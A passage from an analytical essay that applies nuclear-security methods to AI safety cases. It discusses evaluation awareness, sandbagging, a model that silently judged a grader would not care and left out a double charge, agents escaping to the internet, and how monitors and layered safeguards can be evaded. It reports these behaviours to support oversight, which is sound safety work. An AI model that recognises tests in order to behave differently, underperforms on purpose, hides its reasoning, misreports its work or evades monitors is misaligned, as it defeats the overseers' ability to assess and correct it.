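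The defences may take longer to change than the document. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise companies that may need the highest levels of protection to start planning now for secure buildings, staff vetting and supplier checks, which could take years. If task length doubled every four months, it would grow 64-fold in two years. So although a company can change an agent's permissions after each review, it has to design its buildings for agents that have not been developed yet.

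## What tests show when the tested system may recognise them

The invented company relies on tests to estimate its agent's skills, and would also need them to support a claim that the agent rarely misbehaves. Both uses depend on the agent acting the same way in a test as it would at work.

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 test tasks without a harmful act. If its true rate of harmful acts were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1 in 1,000. The company can then be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This is an example of the *rule of three*, under which *n* trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of about 3/*n* on the failure rate. The rule works for drugs and parachutes if the trials resemble real use.

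Statisticians call this condition *external validity*. The US standards agency NIST raises it in connection with AI models that pass tests in ways the testers did not intend. The condition also fails if the agent behaves differently in tests than at work. Suppose the agent would do harm only when it believes nobody is watching, and it recognises 99% of tests. It will behave well in 2,970 of the 3,000 tests whatever its aims, so only the other 30 provide any information.

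| Share of tests the agent recognises | Informative tests out of 3,000 | Upper bound on harmful acts when it feels unobserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 300 | 1% |
| 99% | 30 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 3 | 63% |

The last figure comes from the exact formula, because the rule of three is inaccurate for so few trials.

An upper bound of 10% is still useful, because an agent that did harm every time it believed it was unobserved would fail the first test it did not recognise. But an agent that did harm on 1% of those occasions would have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. If it carried out a million tasks a year and never mistook one for a test, it would commit about 10,000 harmful acts each year.

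To get back to a bound of 1 in 1,000, the company would need 300,000 tests of the same kind. Reducing the share of tests the agent recognises from 99% to 90% would be as useful as running ten times as many tests. The company also has to know that share, and it can't work it out from the test results, which are the same in every row of the table.

Even an accurate measure of how often an agent recognises tests could mislead. The agent might usually be unable to tell tests from real work, but be certain that one real task in 100 is genuine because no tester could have imitated it. If it did harm only on those tasks, it would seem bad at recognising tests, but no test would reveal the harm.

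### Volkswagen's diesel cars

A machine does not need to be intelligent to defeat a test in this way. From 2008, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the official laboratory test from how the car was running. The software switched the emission controls fully on during the test but reduced their effect on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides.

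The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, commissioned West Virginia University to test cars on the road. John German, who worked on the project for the council, had expected the American cars to be relatively clean. The university's researchers drove the cars with portable measuring equipment on board and found that one Volkswagen exceeded the American emissions limit by as much as 35 times, although the same cars passed in the laboratory.

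Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled cars for a repair that made little difference. It admitted using the software in September 2015, after regulators threatened to withhold approval of its next models. The Environmental Protection Agency then accused the company of breaking the Clean Air Act.

More laboratory tests would not have helped, because the software recognised them all. A few road tests were enough because the cars failed so often outside the laboratory. An AI system that caused harm on one task in 1,000 would be much harder to catch, even with tests it could not recognise.

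Higher emissions on the road than in the laboratory did not by themselves prove that Volkswagen had cheated, since some diesel cars without such software also polluted more on the road. Investigators had to rule out innocent explanations, as they must when an AI system behaves differently in tests and in use. Volkswagen's engineers had written the rule for when the software should switch, so someone could in principle find it in the code. Nobody writes such a rule into an AI model, but the model might acquire one in training.

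### How well AI systems recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's recognition that it is probably being tested. In March 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of how evaluation awareness grew in its model o3 during reinforcement learning meant to improve the model's abilities, before any safety training. In tests of whether the model would misbehave, the share of runs in which it wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although OpenAI had not trained it on tests of that kind. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, so the model was not calling everything a test of its conduct.

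In both kinds of test, the model also increasingly engaged in what OpenAI calls *metagaming*, which means reasoning about grading or oversight that is not part of the scenario. Metagaming increased even in a scenario where the total length of the model's reasoning hardly changed.

Later training had mixed effects. In a scenario that tempted the model to falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7%, and misconduct from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight. OpenAI was still working on a way to tell which had happened.

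Counting what a model writes therefore gives only a lower limit on what it recognises. Researchers can also ask the model directly. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to judge 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. It measured how often a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would give 50%. The models scored between 76% and 89%, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than its predecessors.

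These scores depend heavily on what the model is asked. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain coding and office tasks, it classed at most 5% of them as tests. When they asked about the origin of the same tasks, it classed more than 89% as tests. They treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted. This holds only if the model answers honestly, but they did not check whether it did, and a scheming model would have a reason to answer dishonestly.

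Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes results from both approaches. Britain's AISI gave the model the role of an AI research assistant and looked for sabotage of safety research. In one set of runs, the model started from scratch and never sabotaged the research. In another, AISI gave it the beginning of a record in which it was already sabotaging the research, and it actively continued in 2 of 1,482 runs. An earlier model, Mythos 5, had continued in 13.6% of runs.

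Opus 5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 9.8% of the fresh runs and 2.8% of the continued ones. AISI attributed the low figures mainly to its more realistic tests. But when AISI showed the model a real record of use beside an artificial imitation and asked which was real, it answered correctly 95% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.7. AISI said its results had "substantial limitations" because it could not rule out that the model recognised the tests without saying so and acted on this.

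Taken at face value, two failures in 1,482 runs suggest a rate below about 0.4%. But if the model silently recognised 95% of the runs as tests and misbehaved only in the others, about 74 runs would be informative, and two failures in 74 are compatible with a rate of up to about 8%. Nobody has measured what share of the runs the model recognised. The 95% in AISI's comparison is not an estimate of that share, because picking the real record from a pair is easier than judging one alone.

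### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test and behave no differently. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight, but its rate of misconduct changed little overall. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment on whether 25 models complied with requests differently when they believed they were being observed. The difference exceeded 1% in only five.

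Other experiments altered the model's internal state and found an effect. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to say that it was in a test, and that in some cases the model became more likely to misbehave. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a similar result from Anthropic, with "modest increases" in some misconduct, particularly cooperation with harmful requests. Anthropic pointed out that suspicion of a test may be part of how the model spots people trying to misuse it. If so, suppressing it would make the model behave worse in a way that does not occur in real use.

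The present evidence supports a small effect in some models. But the experiments that found little effect had to create a situation that would seem unobserved to the model. If a model recognised both the "observed" and "unobserved" versions as tests, it would behave equally well in each, and the researchers would find no difference.

### Deliberate underperformance

An AI system could also perform below its ability in a test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. Suppose the company's agent can complete 40% of a set of hacking tasks but completes only 10% in the test. The company would then describe a weaker attacker in its threat statement and might approve a monitor that is good enough only against that attacker. It would also judge its later defences against the same description, so the process might not reveal the mistake.

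A system that passes a test can do the task, unless it cheated, but one that fails may be unable to do the task or may not have tried. A safety case like the one sketched by Buhl and colleagues argues that a system is not capable of serious harm. If the system may not have tried in the tests, that argument still depends on the system's aims. Nuclear officials can also underestimate an adversary who hides its strength, but they do not rely on testing the adversary to estimate that strength.

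OpenAI tested o3 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by telling it that scoring above a certain level on a quiz would prevent its release. The final version sandbagged in 10.8% of runs, up from 1.7% before the later training. OpenAI also reversed the rule, so that low scores would prevent release. During the earlier training, the model's reasoning about the evaluation had increased only under the original rule, which gave it a reason to do badly. The scenario was artificial, since developers do not normally tell a model that a good score will count against it, but a model might work that out from published safety policies.

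In its audit of Opus 5, Anthropic had an AI grader look for sandbagging in 850 records from tests of dangerous abilities. The grader rated 18 records as at least slightly concerning. In 16 of these, the model had noticed a way to score more points and rejected it as cheating or contrary to the spirit of the task. Anthropic saw no sandbagging that would have affected the results. This is good evidence against frequent, obvious sandbagging. But Anthropic calls the audit "lightweight", and the audit's value depends on whether the grader would have recognised a subtle case.

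### Testing the testers

Researchers can check their methods on models they have deliberately given a hidden flaw. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) did this as a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless the prompt contained a password, and the second team had to work out which models were sandbagging. The password let the first team confirm that the two models had the ability they were hiding. The first team also gave the models harmless oddities to confuse the second.

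The testers had 160 hours of work between them to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine the models' internals. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and labelling all three honest models sandbaggers. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, one fewer than if they had called every model honest.

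Training was more useful than this score suggests. Training on a single worked example of a test question restored both sandbaggers' full performance. It also improved some of the honest models, so the testers could not treat an improvement as proof of sandbagging. But a company writing a threat statement mainly needs to know what the agent can do, so it can use the improved score without deciding whether the agent had been sandbagging.

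Taylor and colleagues caution that their models may have been easier to restore to full performance than a model that deliberately underperforms without being trained to. The researchers had directly trained two models to underperform, both from the same base model. The contest also involved only one team of testers, so it does not give a reliable detection rate.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) applies the same idea to recognition that a model doesn't state. The researchers trained a model to leave a marker in its answer whenever it recognised a test, usually without saying so. They can then check whether a detection method finds the marked cases. A method that fails this check is clearly inadequate, but even one that passes might still miss recognition that developed without deliberate training.

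### Searching for the worst case

A *red team*, which attacks a system on its owner's behalf, looks for the situations in which the system behaves worst instead of sampling typical ones. Force-on-force exercises at nuclear plants do much the same. The rule of three does not apply to this search because the trials are not a random sample. A red team that finds nothing therefore needs another way to report its result.

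Tests could report how much effort it takes to get past a system's safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* describes a safety case that estimates this effort for malicious users, then uses a risk model to estimate how many of them it would deter. If skilled testers need 200 hours, for example, many malicious users will presumably give up.

This reasoning suits human misuse, which is what the AI Security Institute wrote it for. A user has to search for a weakness as the red team did, so the team's hours roughly indicate how long a user would need. But a model that misbehaves whenever it is confident that a task is real will do so during ordinary work, without anyone searching for a weakness. A red team might spend 1,000 hours without creating one convincing imitation of a real task. Its search is most informative when it finds misconduct, since one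 confirmed case can refute a claim that thousands of clean tests seemed to support.

### More realistic tests

Tests are more often informative when they are harder to recognise. A developer can start with a real conversation, remove the last few messages and let the tested model continue from there. But traces of the original remain. Li and colleagues replaced up to nine messages in this way, and the models' judgements still depended on which company's model had written the original conversation.

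The subject of a test can also reveal that it is a test. A test for sabotage has to offer the model something worth sabotaging, which most ordinary work does not. AISI thinks this partly explains why every model it tested could tell its sabotage tests from real use when asked.

Realistic tests can also be dangerous. Volkswagen's cars did little extra harm during a few road tests, but an AI agent with access to real systems can do real damage, as AISI's hacking exercise showed in July 2026. A developer can let an agent edit a copy of its training programs and discard the result, but can't safely test whether the agent would escape by giving it a real way out.

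### Looking inside the model

Developers can also examine a model's *internal representations*, the patterns of numbers it computes while working. For Opus 5, Anthropic used a tool that translates these patterns into short phrases. While auditing expenses in one task, the model found that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. It wrote that it would include both charges and mention the overlap. At that point, the tool produced phrases such as "the grader likely won't care", although neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning had referred to a grader. The final report included the double charge and did not mention the overlap.

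No one reading the model's text alone would have found this. But the phrases are another AI system's translation and may be wrong. They also came from an earlier version of Opus 5, and mostly from records that monitoring had already flagged, so they don't show how common such hidden reasoning is. Outside testers usually can't run these checks, because companies don't give them access to the internals of the companies' leading models.

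A tester who can find a model's internal pattern for "this is a test" can try to suppress it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model trained to add certain labels to its code in tests but not in real use. Shifting its internal state towards real use made it add fewer labels. However, thezvi reports that suppression made Opus 4.6 say less about tests but had little effect on whether it silently recognised them.

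OpenAI warns that also using these detectors in training, to penalise a model for thinking about tests, could teach it to avoid detection. The developer would then see fewer warnings whether or not the problem had gone away, and could no longer use the detectors to find out.

### Watching real use

After release, a developer can monitor real tasks instead of imitations. Suppose a monitor that detects half of all harmful acts checks a million tasks and finds none. The developer can then be 95% confident that the rate of harmful acts is below about 6 in a million. Showing this with tests would be very expensive.

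The developer still needs to know what share of harmful acts the monitor would recognise, and the monitor must not change how the model behaves. OpenAI worries that a model might behave well only where it expects oversight. Its behaviour could then be worse on unmonitored tasks than on monitored ones, and a random sample would be informative only if the model could not predict which tasks were in it.

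Anthropic monitored Opus 5 inside the company and found attempts to get around restrictions or gain improper access in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. It judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task in these cases, and found no malicious acts or evasion of oversight. OpenAI found metagaming in about 0.01% of a sample of internal coding conversations and 0.03% of a sample of ChatGPT's replies. The model did not show awareness that it was in real use in any of the cases OpenAI confirmed.

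Monitoring cannot support the initial decision to release a system, because it produces evidence only after release. A developer can begin with a few low-risk tasks and widen the system's access as the record grows. But a system that waits for an important opportunity may have a clean record until it gets one, so a million harmless answers to customers are weak evidence of what it would do with access to its successor's training programs.

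## What a safety plan must add for an adversarial hazard

If an AI agent can do serious harm, its developer needs more than good test results and a clean record, since a scheming agent would produce both. Nuclear security suggests seven additions to an ordinary safety plan:

1. a written description of the AI adversary the developer assumes, with a reason for every exclusion
2. a list of the outcomes to prevent, and of the few systems that staff must protect to prevent them
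3. arguments that do not multiply the failure rates of safeguards as if they were independent
4. claims that hold even if the AI is trying to defeat the safeguards
5. tests by a mock adversary who is independent of the developer
6. a decision on what the AI may learn about the safeguards
7. a named party responsible for anything above the stated limit, or a commitment not to build beyond it.

A developer can adopt all of these additions without deciding that its AI is hostile. If tests show that a system is too weak to do serious harm, the developer can record that as an exclusion and stop there.

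### Plans and laws in late 2026

Several companies and governments have written rules that cover part of this list. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines cover only this stage of training, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, adds that a model must also pass a safety review before employees use it, and another before the public does.

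The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls for a "strong argument" that a system is safe at each of four levels of dangerous capability. Anthropic presents these as recommendations for the whole industry and does not promise to meet them alone. It commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why it is going ahead.

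The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers models that might undermine human control. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents.

| Document | Status | What it asks about an AI that works against its safeguards | Main gap |
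|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training guidelines | Voluntary, still developing | Containment, monitoring and checks for test recognition | Leave out use after training |
| Anthropic's policy | Voluntary | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage | Firm promise to delay only while Anthropic is ahead |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Voluntary | Tests of whether a model could undermine human control | Leaves safeguards for the most capable models to future research |
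| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to legal compliance | A security goal that names the attackers to stop | Developer decides how strong they are |
| SB 53 | Law | A published account of how the developer handles models that get around oversight | No standard for how much protection is enough |

### Describing the adversary

A developer should describe the attacker before designing the defence, as officials do when they write a nuclear design basis threat. The description should include how many copies of the AI system will run and what they can do.

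Anthropic has part of such a description. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a "moderate capacity for autonomous, goal-directed operation and subterfuge". A system counts if it could commit sabotage "either deliberately or inadvertently", so Anthropic does not have to settle what the system intends. But "moderate" is not a measurable threshold, so two reviewers could disagree about whether a model had reached it, and neither could prove the other wrong.

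Google DeepMind asks whether a model could undermine human control if nobody added further safeguards. This resembles the nuclear rule that officials should ignore existing defences when they assess an attacker. Under the EU Code, each company should name the threat actors its security must stop, including insiders, among them models that might copy themselves or commit sabotage. The Code is probably the closest any official text comes to requiring a design basis threat for AI. However, a company can name an attacker without describing its capabilities, which engineers need to know to design a defence.

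OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to give a complete account of the remaining risks. thezvi's mostly favourable review, *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, raises a concern about this "enumeration pattern", presumably because a list of risks doesn't protect against one that nobody listed. Describing the attacker instead of its attacks reduces this problem, though the developer may still overlook one of the attacker's skills.

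A reviewer would want to see the model version and the test or record behind each entry. Each exclusion should also have a condition that cancels it, such as a new network connection. The reviewer could then give an outsider a month to show that one of the excluded models belongs in the description.

### The outcomes and the systems to protect

Nuclear analysts identify vital areas by starting with an unacceptable release and working back to particular rooms. AI developers and legislators have described unacceptable outcomes, but an engineer can't work back from their definitions to decide which server needs the most protection. Anthropic wants to prevent sabotage that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage.

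The developer therefore needs to identify intermediate outcomes that happen on its own computers. Anthropic mentions two. An AI system used inside an AI company might manipulate how the company trains and releases later models, or the evidence that staff use to judge whether those models are safe.

If staff judge a model by reading transcripts of its tests, an agent that can alter the transcripts can influence the verdict. The place where the company stores them is therefore a vital area. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends tamper-proof records of what agents do, which would protect the stored transcripts. The program that writes the transcripts and the one that adds up the scores are also vital areas, because tamper-proof storage would preserve any false records they produced.

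Anthropic has a broader plan, which it calls "eyes on everything", to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. This would help with systems that nobody thought to list. It would not show staff where to put the strongest protection, and the AI that searches the logs would also need protecting.

A reviewer could check the list by asking for a diagram that connects each outcome to the combinations of systems an agent would have to control to cause it. Someone who did not draw the diagram should then try to reach one of the outcomes without controlling any listed system.

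### Safeguards that fail together

OpenAI says it uses four layers of protection, so that if one fails, the others can prevent harm or raise an alarm. It concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely only on isolating its models.

Some of these layers may share a weakness, like backup pumps on a single cable. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning depend on the model writing its intentions down, and so do many tests before release. A model that learned to leave its intentions out could defeat both. During training and before release, OpenAI measures *monitorability*, its term for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour. It also recommends that automatic graders not see the reasoning, so that training does not teach models to hide it. These measures make this failure less likely, but both safeguards still depend on the model writing its intentions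 down.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a monitoring system that combines different kinds of evidence. One part looks for patterns in the model's internal activity. Other AI models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and can read the whole transcript. A model might word its output carefully enough to deceive the reviewing models and still show a suspicious internal pattern. But if the reviewing models examine only what the internal check has flagged, the monitored model needs to evade only that check.

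The developer should test every pair of safeguards together and state what single discovery would defeat both. A reviewer can accept the product of their miss rates as the combined miss rate only if the developer measured the second safeguard's rate on cases that had already got past the first. Even then, an adversary can choose the worst of those cases.

### Assuming that the AI will try

Nuclear analysts usually set the probability of an attack to 1 and ask whether the defence would stop it. An AI developer can do the same by claiming that the model would fail if it tried to escape, rather than that it will not try.

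In November 2026, OpenAI agreed that Apollo Research would assess four claims about its models. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the claims are that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out subversion, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable. Only the last claim covers what happens if a model does try. The others are worth investigating, but a scheming model would do its best to make them look true.

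Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that it will keep meeting its own standard for misaligned AI, because AI systems may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". Once AI systems can automate AI research, Anthropic wants developers to consider whether AI has manipulated much of the key evidence. Until then, it allows developers to rely partly on evidence that their models are not inclined to deceive people.

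OpenAI already runs one test that assumes an attack. Teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape the boundaries around them or contact agents from whom they should be isolated. This is a good way to find weaknesses at the speed and scale of a real AI attacker. But the models might hold back, either because their training discourages such behaviour or because they are deliberately underperforming. OpenAI can check for this by planting known weaknesses. If the models report only four of ten, their failure to find anything else is weak evidence that no other weaknesses exist.

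Monitors also have to detect an attack early enough for people to stop it. OpenAI ran its new monitors on the record of the July attack, and they raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before the breach at Hugging Face. Business Today also reports a case from September, in which a model in training reached the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The September case is better evidence than the replay because the model could respond to the safeguards.

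After an alert, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is false before the process must stop, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If detection takes 15 minutes, an agent could have up to about 45 minutes before it is stopped. A response in that time is fast enough to stop a theft that takes days, but too slow to stop sabotage that takes seconds.

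### One claim, written twice

Suppose the invented company wants to claim that its agent will not plant a harmful change in the programs that train its next model. An accident-style argument might start with the agent's 100,000 edits a year. In tests, one edit in 10,000 was harmful, so the company expects ten harmful edits a year. An automatic check misses one harmful edit in 100, and a human reviewer misses one in 20. The expected number that get past both is 10 × 1/100 × 1/20 = 0.005 a year, or about one every 200 years.

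This argument would be reasonable if the harmful edits were mistakes and the reviewer did not tend to miss the same ones as the automatic check. An adversarial agent may attempt more sabotage at work than it did in tests. The company also measured the miss rates on clumsy errors, but an adversary would write edits that look innocent to both the check and the reviewer.

The company can instead claim that no harmful edit will get through even if every copy of the agent tries, using its normal access and knowing how the review works. The claim then no longer depends on how many attempts the agent makes. To test it, the company gives an outside team the agent's permissions and everything the agent can read. The team writes 100 harmful edits, and 30 get past both the check and the reviewer, compared with the one in 2,000 expected from the accident-style argument.

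The new claim is false, and measuring the miss rates more precisely would not make it true. An agent that made the same discovery as the team could submit only the kinds of edit that work, so its success rate might be well above 30%.

The company has to change its safeguards instead. Its engineers work back from the harm and find that a bad edit could do lasting damage in only 12 of its 400 training programs. They move those 12 to computers that the agent can't reach, where staff write the code without the agent's help. The agent keeps editing the other 388, because staff can undo any damage there.

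| | Accident-style argument | Argument against an adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | A harmful edit gets through about once in 200 years | The agent cannot change any of the 12 programs, even if it tries |
| Number of attempts | Ten a year, estimated from tests | As many as the agent wants |
| What prevents harm | A check and a reviewer | Keeping the agent away from the 12 programs |
| Evidence | Miss rates on ordinary mistakes | An outside team with the agent's access cannot change the programs or find a thirteenth |
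| When the argument expires | When the rates change | When the agent's skills, numbers or access exceed the description |

The second argument also has weak points. The list of 12 may be incomplete, the agent may find a flaw in the separation, or it may persuade an employee to make a change on its behalf. The outside team can test for all three, but if it finds no weakness, that shows only that it found none in the time it had.

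With the new claim, the company also gives up the figure "once in 200 years", which is easy to compare with the risk of a fire or a power cut. But that figure would have misled anyone who used it to decide how much to spend on protection against sabotage.

### An independent mock adversary

Nuclear regulators test a site's guards with force-on-force exercises. The nearest development in AI is the *embedded evaluator*, an outsider who works within the company. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

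Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and internal tools. METR can publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can say publicly what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether it agrees with the removal. Other evaluators have less freedom. For example, SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

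Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September to match Anthropic's commitment. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the research groups METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi welcomes the choice of groups but says the terms fall well short of the pledge. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's work will last six weeks. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

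Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say that OpenAI refused. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said this structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have their own dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms do give the company some control over what outsiders can report.

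Embedded evaluators read documents, talk to staff and run tests, whereas a mock attacker tries to get past defences that are in use. METR has done something closer to a mock attack by stress-testing OpenAI's monitors, and the two organisations have provisionally agreed on a broader exercise.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, objects that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. This is a good reason not to treat their approval as an audit of the whole company. The objection applies less to a mock attack on a few protected systems, because one success is enough to refute the company's claim.

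A company could follow every procedure an audit checks and still fail to stop its agent. Illinois's SB 315 provides for audits, and Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year of whether it followed the main procedures in its policy. Anthropic says this review does not judge the results.

Anthropic's policy provides for outside review of its reasoning, but requires it only when a Risk Report both covers a model that can automate AI research and omits information important for judging the risk. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's list of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review and must approve the reviewers. METR has already reviewed several of the reports.

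For a mock attack to count as evidence, the attackers should choose the scenario and keep it secret from the staff who run the defences. Both sides should agree beforehand on what counts as failure. The attackers should be free to publish the result, and should try again after the developer has made repairs.

### What the AI may learn about the safeguards

AI developers, like nuclear regulators, need to keep some details of their defences from potential attackers. But SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, which future models may read.

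Internal openness can cause the same problem. Anthropic promises to share its complete Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder for managers to mislead the public without anyone noticing. But an agent that works with those employees' files might be able to read the reports too. Anthropic lists legal duties, trade secrets, public safety and privacy as reasons for removing information from the public version, but none of these refers specifically to keeping information from its own models.

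OpenAI's guidelines cover one kind of knowledge, whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Developers should track this and set limits that block further progress, The Indian Express reports. The rule would be useful if developers could measure recognition reliably, but a model may recognise a test without saying so.

The developer should separate the safeguards that work even if the AI knows about them from those that need secrecy. Removing an agent's permission to edit a program is of the first kind, but a monitor that looks for particular warning signs may fail because an agent that knows the signs could avoid them. The developer can publish the safeguards that do not need secrecy, and should keep the details of those that do out of training data and out of files that agents can open.

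A reviewer can check this by searching the training data and access records for the secret details. The mock attackers should receive the full documentation for the other safeguards. If the developer has not decided whether a safeguard needs secrecy, the reviewer should assume the AI knows about it.

### Who takes over above the limit

If a threat exceeded what a nuclear operator is required to defend against, the State would take over. No public force has agreed to do the same for an AI developer, so a developer's main alternative is to promise not to build or run any AI system that exceeds its own threat description.

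Anthropic used to make a promise of this kind. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risks acceptable. The 2026 policy is weaker. Anthropic promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead, though it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

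Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers stop and others continue, the least careful will set the pace. This may be true, but it makes the limit depend on competitors, and an agent does not become easier to contain because a competitor has one like it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says that being honest about these constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow. It also warns that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

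*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* also criticizes the timing of Risk Reports, which does not match the schedule for new models. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising a separate analysis whenever it publicly releases a significantly more capable model. For a model used only inside the company, however, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks. An agent could do a lot of work on its successor in that time.

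OpenAI has shown that it will sometimes hold back a training run or a model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that in August 2026 the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. In September, it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more likely to act without permission. These decisions are better evidence that OpenAI will stop than a promise would be. But a company that decides case by case can also decide to continue, especially if it is losing customers.

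OpenAI's guidelines name the people who should approve a training run. thezvi lists them as the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and would add the board and some technical staff. The guidelines also ask for written dissents. These rules make clear who is responsible, but all three approvers work for the developer.

Companies have also proposed limits that would apply to everyone. OpenAI says that nobody should pursue fully autonomous self-improvement by AI until it is safe, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. It later suggested requiring developers to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing a series of agreed capability limits. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written with the help of AI, notes that the proposal leaves open the exact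 limit and how a developer would pass the first check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027, and it could settle these details.

A reviewer should look for a limit the developer wrote down before building the model, and for a named person with the power to stop the work. A drill would show whether that person can stop it in practice and how long that takes.

### Cost and false assurance

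These requirements add work and delay. eWeek describes a "substantial safety overhead" from OpenAI's new controls, and OpenAI agrees that its requirements slow down releases. In the invented company, staff have to write 12 programs without the agent's help. A developer may also lose business if it adopts such requirements and its competitors do not.

Most of the burdens apply only to capable AI systems, and the strictest measures apply only to the short list of programs and records that need protection. Going without these measures can also cause delays, since OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after the July attack. These points partly answer the objection about competitors, but only shared rules could answer it fully.

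A more worrying objection is that a plan can meet every requirement and still give false assurance, because the developer assumed too weak an adversary. The invented company's 2,000 copies had about an 86% chance of stealing the model's weights if they all tried at once. If its threat description had assumed only 100 copies, the company would have put the chance at about 10%, and it could have shown a reviewer calculations with no errors in them.

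A developer can reduce this danger by reporting how its conclusion changes when the adversary is stronger than it assumed. For example, it could repeat the mock attack with twice the time and ten times as many copies. If the defence fails against an adversary only slightly stronger than the one described, even a small underestimate of the adversary's strength could make it inadequate. Outsiders should also be able to challenge the developer's description of the adversary, as critics of the American DBT have tried to do.

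The developer might also repair only the failures it sees. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that employees had found failures that earlier tests of a model had missed. The company paused access, built new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and then restored limited access. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thezvi warned that a developer who keeps patching the latest problem is "sitting on a time bomb". After many repairs, most of the remaining failures may be ones the tests cannot detect.

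A safety plan must include investigating failed attempts as well as successful ones, as Yudkowsky's non-adversarial principle implies. thezvi wants OpenAI to count an attempt as a misalignment incident even if a safeguard stops it or the model gives up. Mock attacks cannot supply this evidence because people arrange them, so the developer has to record what its models try to do in ordinary work.
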